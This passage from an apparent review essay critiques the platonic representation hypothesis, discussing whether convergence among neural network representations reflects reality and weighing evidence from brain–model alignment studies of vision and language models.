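Bangachev and colleagues also dispute why wider models score higher. They think real representations are too orderly to behave like noise, and that a wider layer helps because it can keep its attributes more separate. This challenges Gröger and colleagues' explanation more than their correction, because the correction shuffles the models' real representations rather than assuming they are random. Bangachev and colleagues say researchers still do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

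These findings are consistent with the contravariance theorems, which allow both distances and nearest neighbours to differ between networks, for instance when one network has duplicate units. The theorems therefore do not explain why the models share neighbours. The comparisons also do not isolate the effect of task difficulty, because the more capable models were generally larger and trained differently.

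### Agreement and truth

Even if a set of tasks forces every capable model into one representation, that representation is the one that works for those tasks, and it need not be true of the world. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, models may all treat grass as part of what makes a cow, and making the other categories harder will not correct them. In Geirhos and colleagues' study of errors, networks with different architectures made similar mistakes that people mostly did not make, which shows that this kind of agreement is a real possibility.

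The idealised proof has the same limitation. A contrastive learner recovers how often observations occur together in its data. People photograph weddings more often than commutes and write about plane crashes more often than safe landings, so two models could agree perfectly on the frequencies in their data and both be wrong about how common the events are.

Huh and colleagues allow for a much weaker reading of "reality". They say an event in their proof can be the state of the world at some moment, but can also be any variable that labels observations, with no further physical meaning. On the weaker reading, models converge on the statistics their data have in common. That is plausible, but it falls well short of the idea, suggested by Plato's cave, that models come to represent the reality behind their data.

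### The brain as independent evidence

If models and brains reached the same representation independently, that would strengthen the case that the representation reflects the world. Huh and colleagues cite the similarity between models and brains as further evidence of convergence, and Cao and Yamins describe evolution and computer vision as independent paths to similar solutions.

Models do not arrive at similar solutions fully independently, because people shape their data and designs. People took the photographs in ImageNet, usually with the interesting object near the middle, and chose its thousand categories. Convolutional networks descend from a model of cells in visual cortex. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to imitate human abilities, and that they all favour designs that run well on the same hardware. Training without labels and using transformers remove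 some of this influence, but people still choose the pictures. Raugel and colleagues found that a network trained on satellite images matched the brain less well than one trained on everyday photographs. Both kinds of picture show the same planet, so the match depends on a roughly human viewpoint.

Language models are even less independent, because human brains produced their training text. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, nevertheless use brain data to test the platonic hypothesis. They review 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025. They reason that if models are approaching a representation of reality, and the brain has one too, then whatever makes models converge should also make them more like the brain. They check this for model size, breadth of training tasks, and training on input from several senses.

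Larger language models usually predicted brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity about as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement at predicting text did not improve the predictions of brain activity, which resembles the plateau in vision.

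The most direct evidence on contravariance comes from training models on a wider range of tasks, and it is mixed. Aw and colleagues reported that training language models to follow many kinds of instruction improved their match to brain activity by 6% on average. Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit once they controlled for model size. Even if the benefit were reliable, it could come from the tasks' resemblance to what people do with language rather than from their number.

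Training on several senses helped more consistently, although one study found that it helped in language and social areas of the brain but not in visual ones. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the platonic hypothesis, though they note that not all the evidence is positive. Their conclusion seems somewhat generous, because in 22 of the 25 studies the researchers fitted a linear map from model to brain, a test that even quite different models can pass. In several of the studies on multiple senses, people in the scanner were also watching films with sound, so a model that handles both pictures and sound would have an advantage whether or not it represented reality any better.
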